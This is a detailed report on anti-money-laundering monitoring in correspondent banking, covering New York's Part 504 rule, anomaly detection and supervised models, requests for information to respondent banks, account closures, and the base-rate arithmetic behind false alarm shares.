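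Finding no suspicious cases in a sample of 200 recipients is weaker evidence than it looks. If 1.5% of 10,000 recipients were suspicious, there would be 150 cases, but a sample of 200 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This kind of test also covers only amounts near the limit, so it would not find launderers who pay 600 companies $100,000 each.

### What Part 504 requires banks to test

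New York State requires testing by law. Its Department of Financial Services adopted a rule known as Part 504 in June 2016, according to Standard Chartered's *New York State DFS Rule 504* (2017), and it took effect the following January. The rule applies to banks that the state charters or licenses, including the New York branches of foreign banks. *NYS Department of Financial Services Adopts Final Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes requirements in the proposed version as going well beyond the federal rules.

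The text on Justia, current to March 2024, requires a bank to test its monitoring system from end to end, before and after launch. Where relevant, the tests must cover governance, data mapping, transaction coding, detection rule logic, model validation, input data and output.

Data mapping transfers each field in a payment message to the right place in the monitoring system. If the debtor agent field is lost in the transfer, the rule for downstream banks will never raise an alert, and reviewers may wrongly conclude that there are no downstream banks. A tester could find this fault by entering an artificial payment from an undeclared bank and checking whether it triggers an alert.

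The bank must also document its rules, limits and assumptions, and keep reviewing whether they are still relevant. It must check that its data are accurate and complete. It must test how well the software matches names in the separate system that blocks payments prohibited by sanctions. The board or a senior officer must certify every year that the bank complies.

Part 504 does not set a minimum share of laundering that a system must catch, so a bank could comply even if its rules work as designed but find very little.

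### Anomaly detection

A rule finds only what its designers had in mind, and a statistical model can take many more signs into account. Jensen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning*, describe the task as estimating a probability:

F(x) = P(y = 1 | x)

Here x stands for the measured features of a transaction, such as its amount and country, and y = 1 means the bank should report it. The system raises an alert if F(x) is at or above a chosen limit.

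A model needs labels to estimate F(x) directly, meaning past cases that someone has marked as suspicious or legitimate. Anomaly detection needs no labels, because it ranks payments by how unusual they are, assuming that the most unusual are also the most likely to be criminal. Jensen and Iosifidis found very few money-laundering studies that used anomaly detection, and found that studies without labels included little evaluation.

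One common method is the isolation forest. The software picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats this until every payment stands alone. An unusual payment takes few cuts to isolate. Suppose 999 new recipients get between $10,000 and $200,000 and one gets $15 million. A random cut between the lowest and highest amounts has a 99% chance of isolating the $15 million at once. The software averages the number of cuts over many such runs and calculates a score:

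score = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is a payment's average number of cuts and c is the average expected for a data set of that size. An ordinary payment scores about 0.5, and a very unusual one scores close to 1.

In their review *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering*, Deprez, Vanderschueren and colleagues (2025, first posted in 2024) tested isolation forests on two public data sets. The Elliptic set contains 203,769 real Bitcoin transactions, of which 4,545 are labelled illicit, though not necessarily for laundering, and 42,019 licit. The other set came from an IBM simulation of payments between people, companies and banks. They used its last 500,000 transactions, of which 1,356 (0.27%) were laundering.

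They gave the isolation forest four kinds of features. Some described the transaction itself, and others described its place in the network of transactions, either through hand-made measures or through DeepWalk and node2vec, two programs that summarise random walks through a network. The researchers used labels to choose the settings, which should have helped. In the table of results, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen illicit transaction scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen licit one, so guessing would give 0.5.

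| Features | Elliptic AUC | IBM AUC | Illicit share of Elliptic's top 1% | Illicit share of IBM's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Hand-made network measures | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepWalk | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Node2vec | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

On the real Bitcoin data, the method did far worse than chance. About one in ten labelled transactions is illicit, but the 1% that the method ranked as most unusual contained almost no illicit ones. On the simulated data, it did much better than chance. With DeepWalk features, the top 1% contained a fifth of all the laundering, although more than 94% of the transactions in it were legitimate.

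When Deprez and colleagues trained models on the Elliptic labels, between 87% and 100% of the top 1% of transactions ranked by each model were illicit. The data therefore contained signs of crime, but unusual transactions were not more likely to be illicit.

### Why unusual does not mean illicit

Deprez and colleagues plotted the scores and found the illicit Bitcoin transactions in the middle of the distribution, among the most ordinary ones. They suggest that criminals imitate average behaviour, whereas honest people are seldom average in every respect. The simulation's designers had inserted laundering patterns, probably without making them look average. I think part of the result may also be due to the licit transactions, many of which came from exchanges and other large services and can look odd beside a private person's.

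A bank would need labels to know that a ranking with an AUC of 0.13 was upside down. If it had those labels, it could train a supervised model instead of reversing the ranking and investigating the most ordinary payments.

A payment is unusual if its features are rare among all payments. To judge whether it is illicit, a bank needs to know how much more common those features are among illicit payments than among legitimate ones. If 0.1% of legitimate payments and 0.1% of illicit ones go out on a public holiday, a holiday payment is rare but no more likely to be illicit than a payment on any other day. If 5% of legitimate payments and 40% of illicit ones are round sums to young trading companies, such payments are quite common but eight times as frequent among illicit payments as among legitimate ones.

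An anomaly detector would pass a furniture maker's illicit $40,000 payment against a false invoice for fabric, because the payment looks ordinary. It would flag the same company's $600,000 purchase of a sawmill, which is legal but very unusual.

Anomaly detection can still pick up a new criminal method that no rule or past report describes, if the method looks unusual.

### Learning from past reports

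A supervised model uses labelled cases to learn which combinations of features went with suspicion. Banks usually take the labels from their own past investigations, but these labels are poor. Jensen and Iosifidis note that banks generally hear little about what became of their reports, so a label may record only what a reviewer suspected. Deprez and colleagues point out that models treat everything nobody investigated as legitimate. If a correspondent's reviewers never recognised false invoices, a model trained on their decisions would learn to treat payments against them as legitimate.

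A bank may also know that an account was suspicious but not which of its payments were. *TRACK* (2026) describes a model that learns from labels on accounts and then ranks individual transactions. The tests used benchmark data with the transaction labels hidden during training.

The most detailed recent result from a working bank comes from OCBC, where Zhang and colleagues built a model to find money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. They trained it on 280 features, with labels from police seizure orders and the bank's investigations. The model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases each week, and analysts have time to review about 100 of them.

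Under the old rules, analysts confirmed 61% of 211 monthly alerts, or about 129 cases. With the model, they confirmed 89% of 302, or about 269 cases. False alarms fell from 39% to 11% of alerts. The analysts also saw written explanations of the model's reasons, which may have influenced their decisions. The confirmation rates do not show how many mules the model missed.

A correspondent could not copy this model because the respondent holds the data it uses: the customer's age, how long they have held an account, the channels they use and any police orders. Fraud victims also tend to complain, which helps the police identify mules, but laundering bribes through false invoices may leave no victim to complain to a bank.

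Other results on real data support the same conclusion, though with fewer details. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports that a 2020 model at the Norwegian bank DNB found 80% of suspicious cases with 51% fewer manual reviews. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a model trained on a Norwegian insurer's claims placed nearly two-thirds of the laundering cases among the 2–6% of claims it ranked highest. Adding labels from fraud investigations improved the model, which suggests that a correspondent with few laundering reports could also train on its fraud cases. None of these results comes from correspondent payments.

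Some banks keep their rules and use a model to sort the alerts. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) cites one such system that removed more than a third of the false alerts and kept 98.8% of the true ones. This reduces the work of reviewing alerts, but it cannot catch suspicious payments that the rules didn't flag.

### Following money through a network

Network methods treat accounts as points and payments as arrows between them, so they can find patterns that no single payment shows. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025), for example, scores each client by the payments within two steps of that client, to catch criminals who split a sum among many helpers.

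Tariq and Hassani, of ING and Eindhoven University of Technology, combined network measures with a supervised model and tested it on IBM's simulated data. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and sensitivity (the share of illicit transactions flagged) and is high only if both are. F1 was between 78% and 81% on data where about 0.1% of transactions were laundering. It was between 38% and 48% where the share was about 0.05%, and the model missed roughly 70% of the laundering there. On part of the same simulated data, most of the supervised models that Deprez and colleagues trained had an F1 of about 2% when they flagged the top 1%. The choice of features and the amount of data can evidently make a large difference.

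Tariq and Hassani also gave their model each account's isolation-forest score. These scores raised F1 from 48% to 64% on one data set when added to the bare transaction data, but by less than one percentage point when added after the network measures. Unusual behaviour can thus be a useful clue if the model can learn from labels how much weight to give it. However, their only real data concerned phishing on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, and the simulation covers payments at many banks, more than any single correspondent can see.

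Bonato, Chavez Palan and Szava (2024), in *Enhancing Anti-Money Laundering Efforts with Network-Based Algorithms*, searched real data on transfers between customers of the Dutch bank Rabobank for money that travels in a circle. Among 1.6 million accounts, they found 183 circles involving 646 accounts, but they did not establish that any were laundering. The algorithm they describe does not check whether the payments in a circle followed one another in time or were of similar size, so some circles may be unrelated payments among people who know each other. *Network Analysis of Global Banking Systems and Detection of Suspicious Transactions* (2025) applies the same kind of search to the Rabobank data.

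The data most like a correspondent bank's come from Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. In *WeirdFlows*, Capozzi, Vilella and colleagues (2025) analysed 80 million cross-border transfers made over 15 months, grouped by account, bank or country. Their method needs no labelled data. For each route between two points, it takes the smallest payment total along the route as the most that could have travelled the whole way, then adds these amounts across all routes. If A pays B $300,000 and B pays C $200,000, up to $200,000 could have gone from A to C. The analyst compares each week's figure with a moving average.

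The researchers looked for attempts to evade sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Direct payments between two European countries barely changed, but the possible flow through one intermediary country rose to about 66% above its expected level. The researchers also followed a bank that another method had already linked to malicious operations, and found that its payments through that country peaked in May and June.

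The bank's experts supported the findings, but Capozzi and colleagues report no error rates, so it is unclear how many harmless changes in trade the method would also flag. A correspondent could run the same analysis using only bank codes. But every transfer in the Italian data involved an Intesa customer whose file the bank could look up, while the New York bank would have to ask the respondent for customer information.

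## What happens after an alert

An alert opens a case, and someone at the correspondent bank has to decide whether the payment makes sense. One such payment is the $180,000 that the Ghanaian bank sent on 4 March to a cement exporter in a higher-risk country. A correspondent can monitor a high-risk respondent's payments in real time, but the FATF expects it to ask most of its questions after the transaction is complete.

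### The first review

An analyst starts with the New York bank's own records: the payment message, the payer's earlier payments, the expected-activity profile and any answers from past cases. Suppose the payer is a building contractor in Accra that has sent 14 payments through this account, none above $30,000. The exporter has a website advertising cement, but its country's company register shows that the business is four months old. The contractor may have won a large project, or somebody may be using the contractor to move money.

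The Wolfsberg Group's *Transaction Monitoring Request for Information Best Practice Guidance* (2022) tells correspondent banks to finish their own review of an alert before they question the respondent. Most alerts are false alarms, and an analyst who finds the explanation in an old file saves both banks the work of an inquiry.

### Alerts closed by software

Even a short review costs money, so some banks let software close alerts that look harmless. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator, found problems with this practice at Community Federal Savings Bank in Woodhaven, New York. The OCC and the bank signed a *Consent Order* on 24 April 2026, which the OCC (2026) published on 21 May. According to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*, the OCC had also taken action against the bank in 2020.

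The OCC found that the bank's payment business had grown greatly since 2020, including payments involving foreign financial institutions, and that the bank had not adjusted its alert limits to match. The bank's triage software had faults in its logic, data and methodology. It closed "a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that people should have reviewed. In several instances, the bank had not determined whether it held correspondent accounts for foreign institutions. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

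The OCC published no percentage and no count of wrongly closed alerts. Accurate software would close most alerts if most were false, so a high closure rate is not in itself a fault. The bank needs to know how many closed alerts deserved a review, which it can estimate by sampling. Suppose the software closes 9,500 of 10,000 alerts a month, and 2% of the closed alerts deserved a review. The bank would be missing 190 cases a month. If reviewers check 300 closed alerts at random, they should find about six of these.

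The OCC ordered the bank to hire an independent consultant to review its past monitoring and decide whether it should have filed more suspicious activity reports. If the bank rejects one of the consultant's recommendations to file, the consultant's report must include the bank's reasons.

### The request for information

The analyst cannot explain the cement payment from New York, so the bank sends the respondent a request for information. The table applies some of the Wolfsberg Group's 30 sample questions to this payment.

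| Subject | Question to the Ghanaian bank | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Account | How long has the contractor been your customer, and is its account still open? | Whether this is a new company, or one that other banks may have dropped |
| Customer | What does the contractor do, and who owns it? | Whether it plausibly needs this much cement |
| Goods | What did it buy, and where did the goods come from and go to? | Whether a sanctioned country is involved |
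| Money | Where did the $180,000 come from? | Whether the contractor's income could cover it |
| Other parties | Is either company acting for someone else? | Whether there is a hidden party or a downstream bank |
| Respondent's view | Are you comfortable with this activity, and why? | How well the respondent knows its customer |
| Future payments | Do you expect more payments like this, and how large? | A range against which to test later payments |
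| Documents | Can you send the contract and the invoice? | Whether paperwork supports the other answers |

The Wolfsberg Group wants correspondents to ask only questions relevant to their concern, rather than use its list as a template, and to explain briefly why they are asking. Requests for documents usually come in a second round.

The respondent generally has 10 to 30 business days to reply. The correspondent should allow longer if the payment is old or the respondent has to pass the questions on to a downstream bank. Meanwhile, the contractor can continue to pay the exporter.

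This exchange is the New York bank's main way to learn who is behind a payment. The contractor's file is in Accra, and the New York bank learns what is in it only by asking. It asks about very few customers. If it sends 180 requests a year to a respondent with 50,000 customers, it learns about at most 180 of them, all chosen because a rule or a model flagged something.

### What counts as an inadequate answer

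The Wolfsberg Group gives no single test for an adequate answer, but its notes on the questions show that it expects a respondent that is comfortable with a payment to explain why the payment is legitimate, how it fits the customer's business and what checks the respondent made. An answer such as "The customer is well known to us and the payment is in order" would therefore not be enough.

A better answer might be that the contractor has banked in Accra for six years, won a contract in January to build a school, and bought 1,500 tonnes of cement. The analyst can test parts of this. She can compare the price, $120 a tonne, with the market price, and a public school contract may appear in the local press.

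A respondent can skip some questions and still give an adequate answer. The Wolfsberg Group says that before the bank asks again, someone who knows the case should judge whether the reply as a whole explains the payment.

If the respondent can't find the answer in its files, it should ask the customer. An honest contractor will send the invoice, but a launderer will learn from the question that a bank has noticed the payment, and will have time to produce a contract that matches it.

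### Secrecy and honesty

Privacy or secrecy law may forbid the respondent to send the information the correspondent requests. The Wolfsberg Group asks the respondent to explain why it cannot send the information and to confirm that it has reviewed the customer's profile. Where the law permits, it should also mention any concerns. It can send a redacted invoice, or confirm that it has read the invoice and that the payment matches. In countries that require customers' consent, the Group recommends that banks obtain it through their account terms.

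A correspondent that receives only a confirmation has the respondent's opinion without the facts behind it. It also cannot easily tell whether the respondent regrets the legal limits on what it can disclose or finds them useful. A launderer who knows how requests work has a reason to choose a bank in a country with such limits.

Dishonesty is harder to deal with, because a respondent that profits from a criminal customer can answer every question fully and on time. The New York bank can check the answers against company registers, market prices and later payments. It could also occasionally ask about a payment to one of its own customers and compare the answer with its own file. These checks would expose careless lies, but probably not a well-prepared false invoice that names two real companies and a normal price.

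### Clearing, reporting and restricting

If the school contract explains the cement, the analyst closes the alert and keeps the answer on file. The next payment to the exporter may then need no new request if it falls within the range the respondent gave. The FATF also wants the correspondent to check, after a request, that its monitoring would detect similar transactions.

If the correspondent is still suspicious after the respondent answers, it files a suspicious activity report. According to the Wolfsberg Group, a missing or inadequate answer may be enough to require a report in many countries. From such a report, the authorities learn that a bank in Accra did not explain a payment, which is much weaker evidence than a forged invoice. The Group lists "defensive" reports, which banks file largely to protect themselves, among the problems that poor answers cause.

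The correspondent can also tell the respondent to restrict payments to or from the contractor until the correspondent gets a proper reply. The restriction doesn't affect the respondent's other customers. But it covers only the contractor, so a launderer who also controls a second company can keep moving money through the same account.

### How the answers change the respondent's rating

A respondent's answers are also evidence about the respondent itself. The Wolfsberg Group wants correspondents to measure how promptly and how well each respondent replies, look for trends, and reassess the relationship if necessary. Under the group's *Financial Crime Principles for Correspondent Banking* (2022), the reviewer considers these results alongside any suspicious activity reports on the respondent or its customers and any unexplained changes in its payments, and compares what the respondent said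 about its controls with how they have worked in practice. The FATF tells correspondents to take past failures to answer into account when they choose how to monitor an account, so a poor record should lead to closer monitoring.

Suppose a correspondent sends 40 requests each to Bank A and Bank B. Bank A answers 38 on time. In five of those answers it reports concerns about the customer, and it has already closed two of those accounts. Bank B answers 24 and reports no concerns about any customer. Bank A has disclosed more problems, but it has also given better evidence that its controls work. A rating that only counted suspicious customers would rank Bank A as riskier and give both banks a reason to report fewer concerns.

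A risk rating can also reinforce itself. If the correspondent sets lower alert limits for respondents it considers risky, they will produce more alerts and look even riskier. The share of alerts that end in a well-founded report is a fairer basis for comparison than the number of alerts, but it also depends on where the correspondent sets the limits.

The Wolfsberg Group suggests that the respondent treat a request for information as a possible trigger for its own investigation. The Accra bank sees the contractor's whole account, so a question from the New York bank may lead it to discover a crime that the New York bank could not have recognised.

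### Closing the account

FATF standards require a correspondent bank to end a relationship if it cannot manage the risks, but the FATF wants it to consider lesser measures first, such as refusing a transaction or limiting its services. The correspondent should tell the respondent's senior management what has to change, and consider giving notice so that the respondent can find another bank. Notice helps the furniture maker, whose bank needs a new dollar account, but it also gives any launderers time to finish moving their money.

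American regulators gave similar advice in 2016. Mondaq's *US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Releases Risk Reevaluation Guidance* describes OCC guidance that banks should tell senior management about decisions to keep or close foreign correspondent accounts, and should consider mitigating information and the effect on access to banking. The Wolfsberg Group does not advise banks to avoid high-risk respondents in general, but it lists some to avoid, including shell banks, unlicensed banks, and respondents that have inadequate controls and will not commit to fixing them.

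Closing the account stops all 3,000 of the Ghanaian bank's monthly payments, including those of customers who have never caused an alert. But the possibility of closure also gives a respondent a reason to answer requests for information. A correspondent can require answers in its contract, and if the respondent doesn't provide them, the practical remedy is to restrict or close the account. This threat is more effective against a bank with one dollar correspondent than against a bank with ten.

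### How far correspondent banking has shrunk

The best public figures come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a central bankers' committee hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which counted active correspondents from Swift messages. The CPMI ended its annual series with the 2022 data, and a BIS official was still using the 2011–22 figures in October 2025. The table gives the changes CPMI (2023) reported.

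| Region | All currencies, 2011–22 | US dollar, 2011–22 | All currencies, 2022 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | −34.2% | −40.9% | −4.2% |
| Americas outside Northern America | −47.1% | −49.9% | −5.9% |
| Asia | −29.9% | −39.1% | −1.7% |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | −45.6% | −2.8% |
| Rest of Europe | −34.2% | −41.4% | −3.3% |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% | −2.3% |
| Oceania | −37.8% | −55.1% | −4.9% |

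The CPMI counts a bank once for every pair of countries in which it is active, so its figures are closer to counts of connections than of banks. A connection disappears from the data whether the correspondent closed the account, the respondent left, or nobody sent a payment that year. The BIS reported a 22% fall in the worldwide total between 2011 and 2019.

Some places lost far more than their region's average. Melanesia, the part of Oceania that includes Fiji and Papua New Guinea, lost 63% of its active correspondents and 76% of its active correspondents in dollars. In Ghana, the number of foreign correspondents per local bank fell by 47%, although having more local banks would also lower that ratio.

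Payment volumes rose over the same period, as Smets (2025), in *Cross-border payments*, pointed out. The remaining connections therefore carry more traffic on average.

### How much of the fall monitoring explains

*Next generation correspondent banking* (Garratt, Koo Wilkens and Shin, 2024) cites a report that banks name compliance risk as their primary reason for ending correspondent relationships, especially in countries with weaker governance. A correspondent has to pay for software, trained staff and reporting systems, and it risks a penalty if it inadvertently reports too little crime. However, the paper describes the evidence that banks are leaving some routes for these reasons as anecdotal.

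The FATF gives compliance a smaller role in account closures, as one of several causes, including low profits. Banks also have an interest in blaming their regulators, because closing an account over compliance costs sounds better than closing it for earning too little.

The location of the largest falls suggests that banks could have left because of either risk or low profit. According to the BIS, the territories with the largest falls up to 2019 were mostly small island states and dependent territories that scored very poorly in Transparency International's ratings of perceived corruption. These places look risky to a compliance department, but they also send few payments, so a bank concerned only with profit would leave them too.

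The timing is a little more informative. If confusion over "know your customer's customer" had been the main cause, the decline should have slowed after the FATF's guidance of October 2016. But in the CPMI's figures, it was steeper in 2017 than in 2016 in six of the seven regions. Banks may have needed longer to react, and the decline might have been worse without the guidance.

None of these sources estimates how much of the decline is due to monitoring, to penalties and to low profits. A hypothetical account shows why that would be hard. Suppose the New York bank earns $8 on each of the Ghanaian bank's 3,000 monthly payments, or $288,000 a year. Each year it spends $72,000 reviewing alerts (60 a month), $72,000 on requests for information (15 a month) and $40,000 on the annual review of the respondent. That leaves a profit of $104,000. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a $20 million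 penalty, the expected cost of penalties is $200,000 a year, and the account has an expected loss of $96,000.

Better rules that halved alerts and requests would save $72,000, but the account would still lose $24,000. Without the penalty risk, it would be profitable at the current cost of monitoring. With costs and risks unchanged, it would also be profitable if the Ghanaian bank sent twice as many payments without causing more alerts. A manager who closes this account could therefore truthfully give monitoring costs, the penalty risk or low revenue as the reason.

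### Where the payments go

The case against closing accounts rests on the warning from the FSB and the FATF that payments will move to less visible channels. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) reports that correspondents had become less willing to take on new respondents, so a bank that loses its account may struggle to replace it. According to Smets, BIS research also found higher transaction costs in countries with less access to correspondents. Higher costs give the furniture maker a reason to try an unlicensed dealer. But the BIS says only that the retreat "might" push payments into less regulated channels, and none of these sources measures how much money has moved there.

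The furniture maker's payments may also return to the New York correspondent indirectly, if the Ghanaian bank opens a dollar account with a bank in another African country that uses the same correspondent. The Ghanaian bank would then be a downstream bank, and the correspondent would find it harder to ask about that bank's customers.

The correspondent has a simple case for closing the account, because it pays for the monitoring and would pay any penalty, while the harm from losing sight of the payments falls mostly on other people. If a respondent repeatedly fails to explain its payments, the correspondent cannot honestly claim to be managing the risk, and keeping the account open means continuing to move money it has reason to suspect.

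The police also lose less when an account is closed if the correspondent's monitoring was finding little. They still lose something, because an open account leaves a record of who paid whom, and a cash dealer may not. Investigators who learn about a false invoice from another source can search the account's record years later, even if no alert flagged the payment.

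## Why most alerts are false alarms

The alert on the $180,000 cement payment was closed after the payment was traced to a school contract. Most alerts also turn out to be false alarms, which people in the industry often sum up as "95% false positives". If crime is rare enough, even a monitor that seldom flags an honest payment will produce mostly false alarms, so a high share of false positives does not by itself show that the software is bad.

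### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Statisticians use "false positive rate" for the share of legitimate items that a monitor flags. Banks usually mean the share of alerts that investigators judge neither unusual nor suspicious, which is the industry definition Redhead gives. A clearer name for the banks' measure is the false alarm share.

The false positive rate can be far lower than the false alarm share. Suppose a correspondent bank handles 100,000 legitimate payments and a few dozen illicit ones, and its software flags 190 of the legitimate payments and 10 of the illicit ones. The false positive rate is 190 out of 100,000, or 0.19%, while the false alarm share is 190 out of 200, or 95%. A manager who takes "95% false positives" to mean that the software flags 95% of legitimate payments overestimates the false positive rate by a factor of 500.

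### How rare crime produces false alarms

The false alarm share depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate. Take N payments. The number of illicit ones is N × base rate, and the monitor flags N × base rate × sensitivity of them. The number of legitimate ones is N × (1 − base rate), and the monitor flags N × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate of those. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

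precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The false alarm share is 1 − precision.

Now suppose a correspondent handles one million payments, of which 100 are illicit. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. These inputs are invented, and the base rate has to be, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. The monitor flags 80 of the 100 illicit payments. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate ones, which is 9,999:

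precision = 80 / (80 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%

More than 99% of the alerts are false, even though the monitor flags most illicit payments and only 1% of legitimate ones. At half an hour each, the 10,079 alerts take about 5,040 hours to review, or 63 hours for every illicit payment flagged.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
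| Sensitivity of 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 illicit payments instead of 100 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| False positive rate of 0.008% | 80 | 80 | 50% |

Raising sensitivity to 100% would hardly improve precision. To get as many true alerts as false ones, the bank would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.008%, or one legitimate payment in 12,500. On these inputs, a monitor with the industry's much-criticized 95% false alarm share would have a false positive rate of about 0.15%, which would make it fairly selective.

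People who forget the base rate make the same mistake with medical tests, as Govind Nair points out in *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (INFORMS, 2025). If a disease affects 1% of people and a test for it is right 99% of the time, then among 10,000 people the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only a 50% chance of being ill.

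Nair suggests judging each warning sign by its likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false positive rate. In the payment example, the ratio is 80% / 1% = 80. Before the alert, the odds that a payment is illicit are 1 to 9,999. The alert multiplies them by 80, raising them to about 1 to 125. A second sign that is eight times as common among illicit payments as among legitimate ones would raise the odds to about 1 to 16, provided the two signs are independent. Often they aren't, and counting both then overstates the evidence. For example, "large payment to a new company" and "large payment to a young company" usually flag the same payments.

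### Where the 95% comes from

Writers on the subject often repeat estimates of the share of alerts that are false alarms. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, puts the average at roughly 90–95%, but it gives the figure as background to its own work on monitoring rules and did not measure it. Redhead gives a wider range of about 70–95% and traces it to publications by PwC (2010), EY and Bain (both 2018) and McKinsey (2020). All four firms sell compliance advice to banks, so they have a commercial interest in portraying current monitoring as wasteful.

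EY's survey, based on interviews with banks that had attended a discussion the firm hosted in late 2017, found that the share of alerts leading to suspicious activity reports had not improved since 2014. Most of Redhead's interviewees estimated that 80–90% of alerts were false alarms and that 2–10% led to a report. Their estimates give the consultancies' figures some support, though compliance officers read consultancy reports and may have been repeating them.

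These two measures need not add up to 100%. An investigator may find an alert unusual and not count it as a false positive, but still decide against filing a report. One bank could quote 85% false positives and another 95% because they classify such alerts differently.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) is a better-documented source. Nineteen members of the institute, an association of large American banks, took part, with assets ranging from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion. In 2017 they reviewed approximately 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That is about one report for every 25 alerts, so roughly 96% of alerts led to no report. This figure is imprecise because one report can cover several alerts and some reports start with a bank employee's own suspicion. But it is based on counts, and it is near the top of the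 consultancies' range.

The study also measured how often reports brought a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, and the median among banks that kept such records was 4%. The Bank Policy Institute later claimed that about 4% of all 640,000 reports drew any follow-up. The survey does not support that claim, because a median across those banks is not the share of all reports, and one very large bank with a different rate could change that share considerably. Investigators may also have used reports that drew no follow-up, since they can read them in a government database without contacting the bank.

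None of these figures is specific to correspondent accounts. The closest is EY's breakdown by line of business, which Redhead reproduces. The share of alerts that led to a report was 14% in retail banking, 5% for corporate customers, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. This seventyfold spread is a good reason not to apply the industry average to correspondent banking, which it does not cover. The share could be lower there, because a payment often looks odd to someone who doesn't know the customer. It could also be higher without the alerts being any more accurate, if respondents' poor answers lead correspondents to report payments that a bank with the customer's file would have cleared.

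### What the newer official figures add

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. These come from every kind of business that has to file, including casinos and money transmitters. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 2.6 million of the 4.7 million reports in fiscal 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal. FinCEN does not publish the number of alerts behind the reports, so nobody can calculate the share of false alarms from its figures.

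Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, opened 11.7% of their fiscal 2025 investigations because of a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering statute. About nine in ten of those started from a suspicious activity report. But 88.6% of the year's investigations had at least one filing on the main subject. Filings therefore seldom alert the tax investigators to a crime, but there is usually one on record when they look someone up.

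The FBI arrested 5,957 people who were "tied to" such filings. FinCEN does not state how many of these cases began with a filing, or whether filings made any difference in the others. In a survey of about 1,400 database users, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, draws a harsh conclusion from these numbers, but the comparison in its title is unfair. Three quarters of the 28.7 million filings are currency transaction reports, which businesses file on cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not anything looks wrong. The 275 investigations are only those that began with a suspicious activity report at a single agency, whose total caseload Anthony estimated from earlier years. A fairer comparison is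 between 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and about 275 tax investigations, or one investigation for every 17,500 reports. That rate is still very low, and it would take large numbers of cases at other agencies to raise it substantially.

Those numbers may not exist. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how they use the reports or how the reports affect cases, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

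### Cleared alerts and filed reports

All these percentages are calculated as if the reviewer's decision were always correct. The New York analyst closed the cement alert on reasonable evidence, which was an invoice, a plausible price and a contract to build a school. That evidence did not prove that the cement arrived, or that the contractor hadn't added $60,000 to the invoice for a friend abroad. Launderers "don't leave a calling card," as one specialist told Redhead, and one who prepares good documents is also counted as a "false positive". Nobody later tells the bank to correct the count.

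A filed report is no more conclusive than an alert. The Bank Policy Institute stresses that filing one does not mean anyone has been found to have broken the law. A bank may file a report only because a respondent did not answer its questions, and the American Bankers Association (ABA) complains that the bank typically never learns what came of the report.

The payment example shows how much this can distort the statistics. Suppose the reviewers recognise only half of the 80 true alerts, and wrongly report 2% of the 9,999 false ones:

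| Payments behind the alerts | Reported | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Legitimate | 200 | 9,799 | 9,999 |
| Total | 240 | 9,839 | 10,079 |

The bank would record 2.4% of its alerts as good, three times the true precision of 0.8%. Five out of six reports would concern honest customers. The cleared payments would still be about 40 times as likely to be illicit as an average payment, so the bank would have reason to keep the files rather than treat the customers as vindicated.

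Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 computer-security staff and interviewed 21, and found that most of the "false positives" the staff complained about were alarms that had gone off correctly but had a legitimate explanation. The cement alert was like this, since the recipient was new, the sum was large and the country was on the list. Better software would still have lacked the information about the school. A bank that holds the contractor's file can clear such an alert in minutes, or prevent it by including the customer's line of business in the rule, but a correspondent usually has to write to the respondent bank in Accra and wait for a reply.

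### Whether the false alarms are worth their cost

Banks and law enforcement agencies disagree about how many false alarms are too many. The argument for tolerating them is that missing a real crime can do more harm than investigating a false alarm. At $80 an hour, the 63 hours of review behind each true alert cost about $5,000, a small sum if the alert uncovers a company that has received $15 million of criminal money, or a payment for weapons.

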